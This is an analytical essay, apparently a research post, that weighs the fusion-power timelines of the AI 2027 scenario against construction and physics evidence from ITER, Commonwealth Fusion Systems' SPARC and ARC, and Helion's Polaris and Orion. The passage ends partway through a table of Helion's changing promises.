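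A special economic zone like those in the scenarios would waive such a hold, and AI could write the missing analyses quickly. But neither would have corrected the edges, which were a real defect that the regulator was asking about and that ITER would have had to deal with under any rules.

The pandemic closed factories, delayed shipping and kept inspectors away from suppliers. ITER lists it among the main causes of delay but does not say how many months it added. The project had announced by October 2020 that it would miss its 2025 target, well before anyone found the cracked pipes. Better planning could not have kept the factories open, but factories with few human workers would have lost less time. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also complicated deliveries, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World's biggest nuclear fusion project faces delays as component cracks*.

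In Baseline 2024, ITER chose to replace beryllium with tungsten as the material for the first wall, the surface that faces the plasma. Beryllium melts at 1,287 degrees Celsius, compared with 3,422 for tungsten. It also wears away under the plasma, traps tritium and is toxic to workers. But even a little tungsten harms the plasma, and ITER can tolerate roughly a thousand times less of it than of beryllium. The switch therefore required more heating power and a system for coating the walls with boron. Manufacturers had already completed more than half of the blocks behind the wall, so the designers had to vary the thickness of the new panels to fit. The Congressional Research Service puts the estimated cost of the change at about $1 billion and counts it as one part of the delay, but does not say how long that part is. Much of the redesign may add no time to the total delay, since ITER is doing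 it while crews assemble the rest of the machine.

Abreu and Pitts say that the evidence for running tokamaks with tungsten walls is much stronger now than when ITER's construction began. Physicists got that evidence by operating other machines for years. A superintelligence in 2010 might have guessed correctly that ITER should use tungsten from the start, but it would have been risking a multibillion-euro machine on a prediction, so neither planning nor faster manufacture would simply have removed this delay.

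### How quickly the work can speed up

ITER's recent record gives some support to the claim in *AI 2027* that good management can greatly shorten construction. The first attempt at assembling a module, in 2021, took 18 months. After the repairs, the next two modules, with much the same parts, took 7.5 and 6.5 months. Crews had used the pause to recheck their instructions and apply what they had learned, and the project bought a second machine for turning the coils upright so that two could be ready for assembly at once. Each lift takes about a day, so a faster crane would save almost no time.

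After welding the vessel, workers still have to install 440 shield blocks, 54 sections of the exhaust system, and 18 kilometers of insulated cable held by about 100,000 clips. They have to measure the finished vessel before they can cut some of the parts to fit. Robots working around the clock would probably do this much faster than people, but the inside of the vessel is crowded, so at some point adding more robots would stop helping.

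China's BEST tokamak in Hefei is the closest public comparison, and its schedule is far shorter. According to Chinese announcements in 2025, assembly began that May and is planned to finish at the end of 2027. Crews installed the base of its cryostat, which weighs more than 400 tonnes, in October 2025. The plan allows less than three years for assembly, whereas ITER restarted work on its modules in September 2024 and will need until 2033 to close its cryostat. The comparison somewhat favors BEST, because it is a much smaller machine and the institute behind it had already made coils for ITER. Its completion date is also still a target, and ITER revised its own target dates many times. Still, if BEST starts up near 2027, it will show that an experienced team under one government can assemble a superconducting tokamak in a few years with ordinary human labor.

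### Was it the politics?

A defender of fast timelines could reply that we can learn little about fusion from ITER, because no sensible builder would divide a machine among seven governments. There is plenty of evidence for this. Members contribute about 90% of ITER in kind, so each member's industry gets a share of the work whether or not that is efficient. Europe and Japan ran separate production programs to make nineteen nearly identical coils. The United States left in 1998 and returned in 2003, and the members then spent 18 months deadlocked over the site. In 2014 an independent report found the project in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul.

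The site dispute is the only cause of delay with a reported duration, and it ended in 2005, so it explains none of the slip after 2016. ITER attributes the latest delay partly to quality problems in "project culture" and overoptimistic planning, but does not say how many months these problems added. Part of the delay can still be estimated. Kramer (2016), in *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats*, reported that outside reviewers considered December 2025 the earliest possible starting date and warned that it left no margin for problems. According to Physics World, the US Department of Energy thought 2028 was more realistic. About three of the nine years between 2025 and 2034 were therefore foreseeable when the members adopted the schedule, and the project should not have promised the 2025 date.

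The improvement since 2023 also supports the objection. ITER did 30% more work in 2024 than in any earlier year, under new management but with the same seven members. That figure is Barabaschi's assessment of his own project, but the modules in the pit support it. Better management evidently mattered, and the members got it without changing the treaty.

The defects are harder to blame on politics. One Korean company made the faulty shields and another made the first misshapen vessel sections, and a single government could have hired the same firms. Politics also doesn't explain most of the schedule after ITER closes the cryostat in March 2033. ITER plans 18 months of commissioning, 27 months of research without tritium, 24 months of further assembly and about ten months of renewed commissioning before D-T operation begins in September 2039. It does not expect to reach a Q of 10 until 2044,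 partly because the machine will spend eight months of every two years in maintenance.

A bolder builder could skip some of these steps. The research phase without tritium exists partly to satisfy the regulator, and someone with several tokamaks could risk one. The first commissioning is harder to skip. Crews have to pump out the cryostat, look for leaks, bake the vessel, cool thousands of tonnes of magnets almost to absolute zero and then bring them up to full current. This takes a year, not counting the six months ITER has set aside for problems. A smaller tokamak would cool faster, but commissioning a machine of ITER's size after assembly would take more than half of the longest interval in the slowdown ending.

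## Commonwealth Fusion Systems: SPARC and ARC

ITER is so large partly because its designers had no practical superconductor for stronger magnetic fields. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which split off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, now has one. It is building a much smaller tokamak, SPARC, in Devens, Massachusetts, and expects it to pass a Q of 1 in 2027. A power plant called ARC would follow in Virginia in the early 2030s. If both machines work on schedule, they will show that a tokamak doesn't have to take as long as ITER's 33-year timeline.

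### Why stronger magnets allow a smaller machine

A magnetic field of strength B can press on a plasma with a pressure of B²/2μ₀, where μ₀ is a constant. A tokamak can use only a small part of this, because the plasma becomes unstable when its own pressure exceeds a few percent of the magnetic pressure. Physicists call the ratio of the two β. The plasma's pressure is proportional to its density times its temperature. At working temperatures, fusion power per cubic meter grows about as the square of each, and therefore as the square of the pressure:

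fusion power per cubic meter ∝ β²B⁴.

At the same β, fusion power per cubic meter rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. The field at the center of the plasma is 5.3 tesla in ITER and 12.2 tesla in SPARC. SPARC's field is 2.3 times as strong, so at the same β it would produce about 28 times as much power per cubic meter.

SPARC will not use all of this advantage. Its ring of plasma has a radius of 1.85 meters, against 6.2 for ITER, so its volume is about one-fortieth as large. At ITER's β it would still produce around 350 megawatts. But the magnets limit SPARC to 140 megawatts in a ten-second pulse, according to *Impact of model uncertainty on SPARC operating scenario predictions with empirical modeling* (Saltzman, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025). It can reach that power at about six-tenths of ITER's β, which keeps the plasma further from instability. The stronger field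 also keeps this small plasma from cooling too quickly, because the nuclei spiral in tighter circles and turbulence carries heat outward in smaller steps.

The drawback is the force on the magnets. The magnetic pressure at the center of the plasma is about 110 atmospheres in ITER and 580 in SPARC. At SPARC's coils, where the field reaches about 20 tesla, the pressure is nearly 1,600 atmospheres. The niobium-tin in ITER's magnets would stop superconducting well below 20 tesla under practical conditions. SPARC's coils use high-temperature superconductor (HTS), a ceramic sold as thin metal-backed tape. It still has to be very cold, but it can carry large currents in much stronger fields than niobium-tin can.

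Nobody had built a large magnet of this kind when the company started. According to POWER Magazine, the company was planning in 2020 to demonstrate a large 20-tesla magnet the following year. It did so in September 2021 with a D-shaped model coil about three meters tall. The coil had no insulation between its turns, so current could flow around a spot that stopped superconducting instead of burning it out. A House Science Committee briefing paper (2021) listed the result as a breakthrough, along with that summer's record laser shot at NIF. The company raised $1.8 billion soon afterward.

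### SPARC in late 2026

SPARC needs 18 of these D-shaped magnets. The company finished testing its first production coils in September 2025, and reviewers from US national laboratories confirmed that they met the specification, according to Commercial Fusion. By late August 2026 the company had tested at least 13, or more than one a month, from a factory that had made none two years earlier. ITER's far bigger coils took about 17 years.

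Workers installed the first magnet in January 2026, and the second half of the vacuum vessel arrived in the spring. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS begins preparing a home for our 100 million degree fusion plasma* explains that crews must measure each half carefully before the factory can make the inner parts to fit it. ITER has the same problem with its vessel. The company is developing a digital copy of its machine with Siemens and Nvidia, but the copy cannot supply those measurements before the steel parts exist. Meanwhile, other crews have been starting up the refrigeration, power and heating systems so that they can rehearse running everything except the tokamak.

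The company described SPARC as about 75% complete in April and about 80% in July. Kaufman reports in *‘It’ll take more’* that chief executive Bob Mumgaard then expected it to be assembled in early to mid-2027. At the April-to-July rate, SPARC would be complete in the summer of 2027, at the late end of his range. But both percentages are rounded, and the last parts of a tokamak may take more or less time to install than the rest.

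The schedule has slipped by about two years since the magnet test:

| Date of statement | SPARC complete | First plasma | Q above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2025 | – | – |
| Late 2024 | – | 2026 | 2027 |
| January 2026 | Nearly, by end of 2026 | 2027 | – |
| July 2026 | Early to mid-2027 | – | 2027 |

The January dates come from *Fusion power nearly ready for prime time as Commonwealth builds first pilot* (Blum, 2026). Completion and first plasma have moved later, but the date for Q above 1 has stayed at 2027, which leaves less time between finishing the machine and reaching the company's main goal. If construction ends in June, the company will have six months to cool the magnets, make a first plasma, raise the power in steps and introduce tritium. ITER allows more than a year for commissioning alone. SPARC is far smaller and its support systems are already running, so it should need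 less time, but a delay into 2028 would not be surprising.

SPARC's two-year slip is much shorter than ITER's nine-year slip. SPARC has one owner, and its coils fit inside a factory. The period most relevant to *AI 2027* runs from the first magnet's installation to the end of construction, about 14 to 18 months. Assembling one small experiment, with its magnet factory already running, would take up most of the 9 to 20 months that the slowdown ending allows for fusion power.

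### The case for a Q above 1

Commonwealth Fusion Systems explained its reasoning in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (August 2026). The company designed SPARC for a Q of about 11, so the machine could fall far short and still pass 1. It says JET reached 0.67 and considers the step from there to 1 small. The company's simulations have correctly predicted the performance of thousands of pulses on other tokamaks. Early reviewers mainly doubted whether anyone could build the magnets, and that doubt has largely gone.

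The company also has two ways to reach that goal. SPARC could run at its full magnetic field of 12.2 tesla in L-mode, the ordinary plasma state below the heating threshold, or at a lower field in H-mode, the state above the threshold, where plasma holds its heat roughly twice as long. Operators would try both and choose the better one.

The argument is good, and the magnet tests strongly support what once looked like its weakest part. But the margin is smaller than the gap between Q = 11 and Q = 1 suggests, because the design value of 11 assumes that SPARC achieves both H-mode and full magnetic field.

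### How much a small error in confinement matters

At the design point, SPARC would produce 140 megawatts of fusion power. Helium nuclei would keep a fifth of this, 28 megawatts, in the plasma. The heating system would add about 13 megawatts, so the plasma would lose 41 megawatts in all. Q, the ratio of fusion power to heating power, would be 140/13, or about 11.

Physicists may have misjudged how well the plasma will hold its heat. The standard formula for H-mode confinement, a fit to data from many tokamaks, has a typical error of about 15%. In that formula, confinement worsens as the heating power P rises, roughly as P^−0.69. The heating needed to keep the same plasma hot therefore varies roughly as the ratio of actual to predicted confinement, raised to the power −3.2. If confinement is 15% better than predicted, the losses fall from 41 to 26 megawatts. The helium alone supplies more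 than that, so the plasma ignites. If confinement is 15% worse, the losses rise to 69 megawatts, the heating system has to supply 41 of them, and Q drops to about 3.4.

Saltzman and colleagues, who work at MIT and the company, used a fuller model and found nearly the same range, from a Q of 4 up to ignition. SPARC has only 25 megawatts of heating, so in the bad case its operators would have to run a cooler or thinner plasma. Q would probably still stay above 1 as long as the plasma was in H-mode.

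The same researchers drew thousands of combinations of the uncertain quantities and checked whether SPARC could succeed with each. In 58% of them, at least one setting of density and temperature gave a Q above 2 within the heating limit. A Q above 1 is an easier target, so its probability would be higher. The 58% figure depends on the spreads the researchers chose and on treating the uncertainties as unrelated, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The result was most sensitive to the power needed to enter H-mode. The success rate rose to 85% when that threshold was 30% lower and fell to 29% when it was 30% higher.

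### Will SPARC reach H-mode?

*Theory for the power threshold of the L-H transition in tokamaks* (2026), by De Lucca, Ricci and colleagues in a Swiss group, presents a new model of the threshold. The model matches measurements from existing tokamaks slightly better than the older empirical formula. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Fusion’s 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (2026) reports the model's predictions for ITER and SPARC, which are both under construction. ITER would need 43 megawatts, give or take 11, and the theorists compare this with 73 megawatts of available heating. SPARC would need 26 megawatts, give or take 7, and has 25, which a 2020 study had found sufficient.

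Other calculations are more favorable. *The power exhaust constrained SPARC separatrix operational space* (2026) places SPARC in H-mode with only 10 megawatts flowing out through the plasma's edge, though it treats the boundary as illustrative and subject to refinement. The estimates differ by more than a factor of two, so the question remains open, and running SPARC is the best way to settle it.

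A lower field would make H-mode easier to reach. The heating antennas work properly only at 12.2 or 8 tesla, so the practical alternative is 8. In the Swiss formula, the H-mode threshold at a given density varies as B to the power 0.6, so it would fall from 26 to about 20 megawatts. But by the fourth-power rule, fusion power at the same β would fall to less than a fifth, or about 26 megawatts. With all 25 megawatts of heating on, Q would barely exceed 1. To get a higher Q, the operators would have to raise β or reduce the heating after the plasma enters H-mode.

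The L-mode route avoids the threshold, but Saltzman and colleagues found it difficult to get a Q above 2 that way. Each of the company's two alternatives therefore has a much smaller margin than the design suggests. They make it likely that some combination of settings will eventually exceed a Q of 1, but a Q near 10, which matters more for a power plant, is much less certain.

### Heat exhaust and disruptions

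Heat that leaves the plasma flows along the magnetic field to a small area of the wall, and a compact machine concentrates it more. SPARC's operators plan to inject argon or neon near the edge, which would radiate much of the heat away before it reaches the wall. Some argon would leak into the core and dilute the fuel. When Saltzman and colleagues varied how well argon stays at the edge, using the range seen in a German tokamak, the success rate ranged from 23% to 76%. Phil Snyder, who heads plasma physics at the company, replies that compact tokamaks run at high density, which makes exhaust easier to handle and offsets the disadvantage of their size. He may be right, but nobody has yet tested this in a tokamak at SPARC's power and field.

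Another risk is a disruption, in which the plasma suddenly loses its confinement and releases its heat and current into the machine within milliseconds. SPARC's plasma would carry 8.7 million amperes. After a disruption, the company could still reach its goal on another pulse, but a bad one could damage the inner wall and delay the work by months. *SPARC as a platform to advance tokamak science* (2025) lists disruptions, heat exhaust and confinement at high field among the subjects that SPARC's data could clarify.

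Andrew Sowder of the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body, told Utility Dive that every approach to fusion needs to be "built, demonstrated, and operated to failure" (*Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). A superintelligence could improve the predictions on these questions and perhaps choose better settings for the first pulses, but it would still need SPARC, or a similar machine, to test the predictions.

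### ARC, the first power plant

ARC would send 400 megawatts of net electricity to the grid from a site in Chesterfield County, Virginia, which the utility Dominion Energy is leasing to the company. Nuclear News' *Google announces power purchase agreement with Commonwealth Fusion* (2025) reports that Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts, and the Italian energy company Eni has signed up for more. According to Utility Dive, the electricity would go into the regional wholesale market, and Google and Eni would buy clean-energy credits. These contracts show demand for fusion power but are little evidence of when it will arrive.

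In April 2026 the company applied to connect ARC to PJM, the largest grid in the United States. This was the first such application from a fusion company. A county planning commission had approved the project in August 2025, but Axios' *Fusion isn't here — but leading startup is making construction progress* (2025) reported that it still needed building and radiological permits. The company aims to break ground in 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Realta Fusion secures HTS magnet supply*. SPARC will have taken about six years from the magnet test to completion. If ARC took as long after breaking ground, it would be finished in 2034. The company could be faster because it now has a magnet factory and an experienced team, but ARC is larger and contains systems that SPARC lacks.

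ARC's design is also at an early stage. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* announced in August 2026 that the US Department of Energy had accepted a "preconceptual" design after a review by 14 independent experts. The reviewers found that the major systems were feasible and could work together. The company has yet to do the detailed engineering, which it wants to adjust to SPARC's results. Starting that work before the results arrive would save time but risk building the wrong machine.

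SPARC will leave several parts of ARC untested:

- SPARC has no breeding blanket, a technology that Sowder calls "immature globally." The company plans to test its version at a new British facility while it finishes SPARC.
- SPARC's full-power pulses last ten seconds, but ARC has to run for most of the year. One day of operation equals 8,640 such pulses, and the wall and magnets would have to withstand the neutrons throughout.
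- SPARC doesn't turn its heat into electricity, so it cannot show whether ARC will produce net electricity.

Money is another constraint. The company has raised about $4 billion, including $1 billion in July 2026. It is putting the new money into ARC, but this will not cover the full cost, according to Fusion Energy Base.

### HTS tape as a fabrication bottleneck

Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026) reports that the company wants to deploy "thousands" of plants. Each would need an enormous length of tape, which manufacturers make by coating a metal ribbon with a ceramic film a few thousandths of a millimeter thick. The film's crystals have to align along the whole length, and a defect can ruin a section. Each coating line works slowly, so a large increase in output requires more lines.

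The length of tape in a tokamak depends on the machine's size and field. Together, the D-shaped magnets must carry about 5 million × R × B amperes, where R is the plasma's radius in meters and B is the field in tesla. For SPARC this comes to 113 million amperes. Each turn is roughly 9 meters long, and one 4-millimeter tape can carry perhaps 200 amperes in such a strong field, so SPARC's D-shaped magnets would need about 5,000 kilometers of tape. Its other coils would add to that. Since a larger machine needs more current and longer turns, the total grows as B × R². A plant with twice SPARC's radius and the same field would use around 20,000 kilometers. The UK wants to build a prototype plant called STEP by 2040, and Tokamak Energy, a British company helping to design its magnets, has a similar estimate of 30,000 kilometers for that plant.

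Commonwealth Fusion Systems obtained SPARC's tape in the five years or so after the 2021 test, which means that its suppliers delivered at least 1,000 kilometers a year on average. World output is higher, because other companies buy tape too. The number of plants that a given output could support is easy to calculate:

| Tape made per year | Plants using 20,000 km each | Plants using 30,000 km each |
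|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | One every 20 years | One every 30 years |
| 10,000 km | One every 2 years | One every 3 years |
| 100,000 km | 5 a year | 3 a year |
| 1,000,000 km | 50 a year | 33 a year |

ITER's suppliers raised world production of niobium-tin strand almost sevenfold. If production of superconducting tape rose by the same factor from 1,000 kilometers a year, making enough for the magnets of one plant like STEP would still take more than four years. Building a thousand plants in ten years would take 2 to 3 million kilometers of tape a year.

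Tape production is limited by the scarcity of equipment that can lay down the ceramic film almost perfectly, rather than by raw material. If the film is two thousandths of a millimeter thick, 30,000 kilometers of 4-millimeter tape contains only about 1.5 tonnes of it, spread over 12 hectares. A robot economy could build more of this equipment, but it would have to start with existing factories.

A better tape recipe could also help directly. If it doubled the current each tape could carry, a plant would need half as much tape, and existing production lines might be able to make the new tape. The price of tape matters too, because each dollar per meter adds $20 million to $30 million to the cost of a plant. At $30 a meter, the tape alone would cost $600 million to $900 million, a large share of the budget for a plant that the company hopes to build for billions rather than tens of billions.

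The industry is starting to expand ahead of demand. On September 30, 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced its largest single tape order, from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura, for a plant it does not expect to start building until 2028. Fujikura has also agreed to supply STEP, so the two projects may compete for the same production lines. In Germany, Proxima Fusion, which is developing a stellarator, a twisted relative of the tokamak, wants to build Europe's first large factory for fusion-grade tape. In September it signed an agreement with the state of Lower Saxony that includes assessing possible sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Proxima announces plan for German HTS production facility* (2026). Fujikura joined the project in October, and the two companies will first evaluate what production would require.

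## Helion and its 2028 agreement with Microsoft

Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, uses magnets that work without extreme cooling, so it does not depend on the supply of superconducting tape. It also plans to generate electricity without a steam turbine and, eventually, to use a fuel that releases far less of its energy in neutrons. In May 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first power plant, Orion, which Helion planned to start in 2028, several years before ARC.

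The agreement's 2028 date comes before the 2029 chapter of *AI 2027*. A single plant producing net electricity would satisfy the looser reading of that chapter, and Helion could build one on schedule without help from superintelligence. Its chances depend mostly on how long its plasma lasts and how much of each pulse's energy the machine recovers.

### One pulse

Helion's machine is a long, straight tube surrounded by magnets and connected to a bank of capacitors, which store electricity and release it very quickly. The plasma is a field-reversed configuration, which holds itself together largely through its own currents, like a spinning smoke ring. A pulse has five steps, and the fusion takes a fraction of a millisecond:

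1. Magnetic pulses form one ring of plasma at each end of the tube.
2. Magnets push the two rings toward each other at up to 1.6 million kilometers per hour.
3. The rings collide and merge in the middle. Their motion turns into heat, mostly in the nuclei rather than the electrons.
4. The magnetic field around the merged plasma rises sharply and squeezes it until nuclei fuse.
5. The hot plasma expands and pushes back against the field. The changing field drives a current in the coils, which recharges the capacitors.

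Most of the heating comes after the plasmas collide, although Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* calls the collision a shortcut to fusion temperatures. Chief executive David Kirtley and his colleague Richard Milroy set out the company's physics case in a peer-reviewed 2023 paper, *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas*. They write that the merged plasma is typically at about 1 keV, or 12 million degrees. If no heat escaped during compression, the temperature would rise as the magnetic field to the power 0.8, so reaching 150 million degrees would take a field about 25 times as strong, for example 15 tesla instead of 0.6.

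The plasma's pressure roughly equals that of the magnetic field outside it, so β is close to 1, far higher than in a tokamak. At the same field strength, raising β from 0.1 to 1 multiplies fusion power per cubic meter by 100. Kirtley and Milroy use this to argue that a less reactive fuel in their machine could outperform D-T fuel in a low-β one. But they compare instantaneous power. A tokamak can run for seconds or hours, while a pulsed machine that stayed at its peak for one millisecond every second would average a thousandth of its peak power.

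### How much fusion is enough

Net electricity requires Q > 1/(*ab*) − 1, where *ab* is the share of energy that makes the round trip from the capacitors into the plasma and back. If 95% returns, a Q of about 0.05 is enough. Kirtley told Scientific American that at that rate, "fusion has to do only that [last] little bit." At 80% recovery, the threshold is 0.25.

The formula assumes that the machine recovers fusion energy as efficiently as it recovers the energy it put in. Neutrons make this impossible, because they fly out without pushing on the field. Without a steam turbine, Helion would lose their energy. If only a fraction *f* of the fusion energy is in charged particles, the required Q becomes

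Q > (1/(*ab*) − 1)/*f*.

| Energy returned | Q needed with no neutrons | With 10% of fusion energy in neutrons | With 80%, as in D-T fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 85% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.25 |

These numbers are still demanding, though they are much smaller than the Q of 2.6 or more for other magnetic machines. Polaris, Helion's current prototype, can store about 50 megajoules. If a full pulse returned 95% of that energy, the machine would lose 2.5 megajoules. To replace the loss with D-T fuel, it would have to release about 13 megajoules of fusion energy, about 50% more than NIF's record shot. If the pulse returned only 85%, it would have to release 44 megajoules.

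The table also treats all the energy as entering the plasma. *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), a paper by the French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas, points out that most of it goes into the magnetic field around the plasma. The machine recovers most of that energy but loses a few percent of it too. If only a fifth of the energy heated the plasma, every Q in the table would be five times as high.

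Recovery efficiency is therefore the most important number, and Helion's published values for it vary. The company claims more than 95% for direct recovery. Kirtley and Milroy give more than 90% for recovery of the input magnetic energy, and more than 85% of the plasma's energy could become useful electricity, according to Helion's models. These figures may describe different steps, so they do not necessarily conflict. Helion has not published a measured round-trip efficiency for a fusion pulse in Polaris.

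Better electronics would help, and Helion has already replaced research-grade switches with solid-state ones meant to survive hundreds of millions of pulses. At one pulse per second, a hundred million pulses would take about three years. In October, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* that the company might receive federal money to develop American-made chips that handle the pulses more efficiently.

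### Helium-3 and the tritium that comes with it

Helion ultimately wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium. The reaction releases 18.3 MeV, all of it carried by two charged particles, a proton and an ordinary helium nucleus. But it needs a temperature of about 200 million degrees, and in a low-β plasma it produces only about a twentieth as much power as D-T fuel under the same conditions.

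Helium-3 is very scarce on Earth, so Helion plans to make it by fusing deuterium with deuterium. According to the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), this reaction has two equally likely outcomes. One produces helium-3 and a 2.45 MeV neutron, and the other produces tritium and a proton. Helion would filter the exhaust gas, reuse the helium-3 and store the tritium, which slowly decays into more helium-3. To breed helium-3 this way, Helion could add extra deuterium to the fuel in its power plants or build separate breeding plants that would run at a slight energy loss.

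Helion's fuel cycle produces neutrons. Making one helium-3 nucleus takes an average of two deuterium-deuterium reactions, which also produce one neutron and one tritium nucleus. These two reactions and the one that burns the helium-3 release a total of 25.6 MeV, and the neutron carries about 10% of it. Some tritium may fuse before the machine can remove it, so Cohen (2023) lists neutrons of both 2.45 MeV and 14.1 MeV for Helion's approach. If all the tritium burned, neutrons would carry 38% of the energy.

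If a company breeds its own helium-3 in this way, its plants would release one neutron for every 25.6 MeV, compared with one for every 17.6 MeV from D-T. That is only about a third fewer neutrons for the same energy, so Kirtley and Milroy's statement that their fuel produces "several orders of magnitude" fewer cannot be true of such a company. The larger benefit is that each neutron has about a sixth of the energy of a D-T neutron, so the machine loses less energy and its walls suffer less damage.

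The cycle would also make a lot of tritium. A set of plants releasing 60 megawatts of fusion energy this way would produce a little over 2 kilograms a year. Kirtley and Milroy say that nuclear facilities commonly store kilograms of tritium in solid form. Stored tritium turns into helium-3 slowly, though. Its half-life is about 12 years, so only 5 or 6% of a stock decays each year, and no plant design could speed that up. So in its first years, Helion would have to get nearly all its helium-3 directly from deuterium fusion.

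Helion says in *Converting fusion energy into electricity* that its machines will start on fuel mixtures that include tritium, not on pure deuterium and helium-3. It plans to replace the tritium with helium-3 as the machines reach higher temperatures and pressures. Deuterium-tritium fuel is much easier to fuse, but its neutron losses put the machine in the last column of the table. Helion therefore has to choose between a fuel that fuses easily and one that suits its method of recovering electricity.

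### What Polaris has shown

Polaris, Helion's seventh prototype, is 19 meters long, and its capacitors would fill 150 shipping containers. In 2021 Helion expected it to produce net electricity as soon as 2024. The company started the machine at the end of 2024 but has not announced that it has produced net electricity.

Helion first used D-T fuel in Polaris in January 2026, about a year after the machine started. In February, Helion (2026) announced that Polaris was the first privately developed machine to achieve measurable D-T fusion and that its plasma had reached 150 million degrees. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan, reviewed diagnostic data and reported seeing evidence of both the fusion and the temperature. Kirtley told POWER Magazine that Polaris was running nearly every day.

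Trenta, Helion's previous prototype, held the company's earlier temperature record of 100 million degrees. The technical summary in Helion's announcement of that result gives a "total" temperature of 9 keV, with nuclei above 8 keV and electrons at 1 keV. The headline figure appears to be the sum of the two. The nuclei, whose temperature determines how fast they fuse, were at a little over 90 million degrees. The February announcement gives 13 keV for Polaris but does not specify whether this is also a sum.

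It also leaves out the density, the confinement time and the fusion energy released, so nobody outside the company can calculate a triple product from it. According to *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019), Helion reported in 2018 that an earlier machine with a field of 8 tesla had held 8 × 10²² nuclei per cubic meter with an energy confinement time of 40 microseconds. A field of that strength could hold such a dense plasma only up to a combined temperature of about 2 keV. The triple product was therefore at most 6 × 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³, little more than 1% of what an ideal D-T plasma needs for a Q of 1. Helion can manage with a lower Q, and Trenta and Polaris are much better machines, but the company has not published how much of the gap they have closed.

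Helion has meanwhile dropped "net" from its goal for Polaris, which is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion" by converting some of the fusion energy into electricity in the capacitors. The company says that "net" did not fit the prototype's commercial purpose and was less clear than it had intended. But the original term was clear enough, and the new goal is much easier because a machine could meet it while returning far less electricity than it used. Helion will measure the capacitors' voltage before and after each pulse and try to show that some of the returned energy came from expansion driven by fusion. This would be new and important evidence that direct recovery works.

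### Can the plasma last long enough?

The most prominent critic is John Slough, whose research on field-reversed plasmas helped start Helion. He hired Kirtley at his small company around 2008 and has since split with Helion. He told Scientific American that firing the plasmas together at high speed and then compressing them sets off instabilities that destroy the magnetic field trapped inside them. He also sees no way for Helion's design to reach the heat and confinement that helium-3 fusion requires.

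Trapped field matters because it largely determines the gain. *Compact Fusion Reactor Based on the Staged Compression of an FRC* describes a closely related design from the University of Washington and MSNW, the company where Slough hired Kirtley. It treats gain as proportional to the trapped magnetic flux times the square of the outside field, and predicts a gain as high as 10 with more than 60 milliwebers of flux. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025), a study tied to Helion's program, extrapolates from older experiments to a Q of about 2 with 20 milliwebers. A Q of 2 would be higher than any value in the table, so Helion could lose much of the expected gain and still succeed, though even that margin may not help if Slough is right that the loss is catastrophic.

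The same study describes some ways a pulse can go wrong. The rings may bounce off each other or merge only partly. The merged plasma can also start to spin and become unstable, which ended Trenta's pulses. Kirtley replies that Slough relies on dated one-dimensional models, and that many instabilities do not have time to grow during so short a pulse. That is plausible, and in many experiments long, thin plasmas have resisted tipping over, one of the worst instabilities. But the simulations in Kirtley and Milroy's paper assume that the plasma is the same all the way around its axis, so they cannot show tipping or this kind of spinning instability, both of which break that symmetry.

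A second dispute is over whether Helion can keep the electrons much cooler than the nuclei throughout the pulse. Helion wants this because hot electrons radiate energy away. In Kirtley and Milroy's model, a plasma of deuterium and helium-3 can release more energy than it loses above about 120 million degrees if the electrons stay cool, but the threshold rises to about 230 million if the electrons are as hot as the nuclei. Polaris's reported 150 million degrees lies between the two. Karl Lackner's group at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany replied in February 2026 that collisions would heat the electrons and make the requirements "much more demanding."

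Helion answers that the nuclei need to stay hotter than the electrons only until the machine has recovered the energy. This works if the pulse is short enough. By the standard formula for such collisions, electrons at 100 million degrees would reach the temperature of the nuclei in roughly a millisecond at the density a 20-tesla field could hold. But Nicolas calculates that with peak fields below 25 tesla, a plasma of deuterium and helium-3 has to hold its energy for more than 10 milliseconds. If the plasma needed close to that long to release enough fusion energy, the electrons would heat up well before the pulse ended.

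Ten milliseconds is also 250 times as long as the confinement Helion reported in 2018. In Kirtley and Milroy's formula, doubling both the radius and the density of the plasma makes it last about 6.5 times as long, so confinement should improve quickly in larger machines. Helion says that Trenta's confinement matched or exceeded the prediction of a formula of this kind. However, *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) reports no significant breakthrough in confinement for this type of plasma. Nicolas told Axios that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude," though he described himself as on the pessimistic side about all fusion companies.

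Helion could settle much of this by publishing the density, lifetime and recovered energy of its pulses. The publications listed in Helion's *Engineered for power generation* include many conference talks, and Kirtley and Milroy wrote in 2023 that peer-reviewed work on Trenta's measurements was under way. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers direct recovery a real advantage if it works, but he told Scientific American that Helion's decision not to publish makes its progress hard to assess. Commercial secrecy may justify withholding designs, but it leaves outsiders to judge the 2028 date largely on the company's word.

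### What Helion has promised Microsoft

Under the 2023 agreement, Orion would start in 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after ramping up for about a year. Constellation Energy would handle the sale of the electricity. Helion would owe financial penalties if it failed to deliver, but the companies have not disclosed the amounts. Later in 2023, Helion announced a 500-megawatt project with the steelmaker Nucor.

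The promise has become vaguer, as Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported in September:

| Date of statement | Polaris | Orion |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | – |
| 2023 | – | Start in 2028, then a ramp-up to 50 MW |
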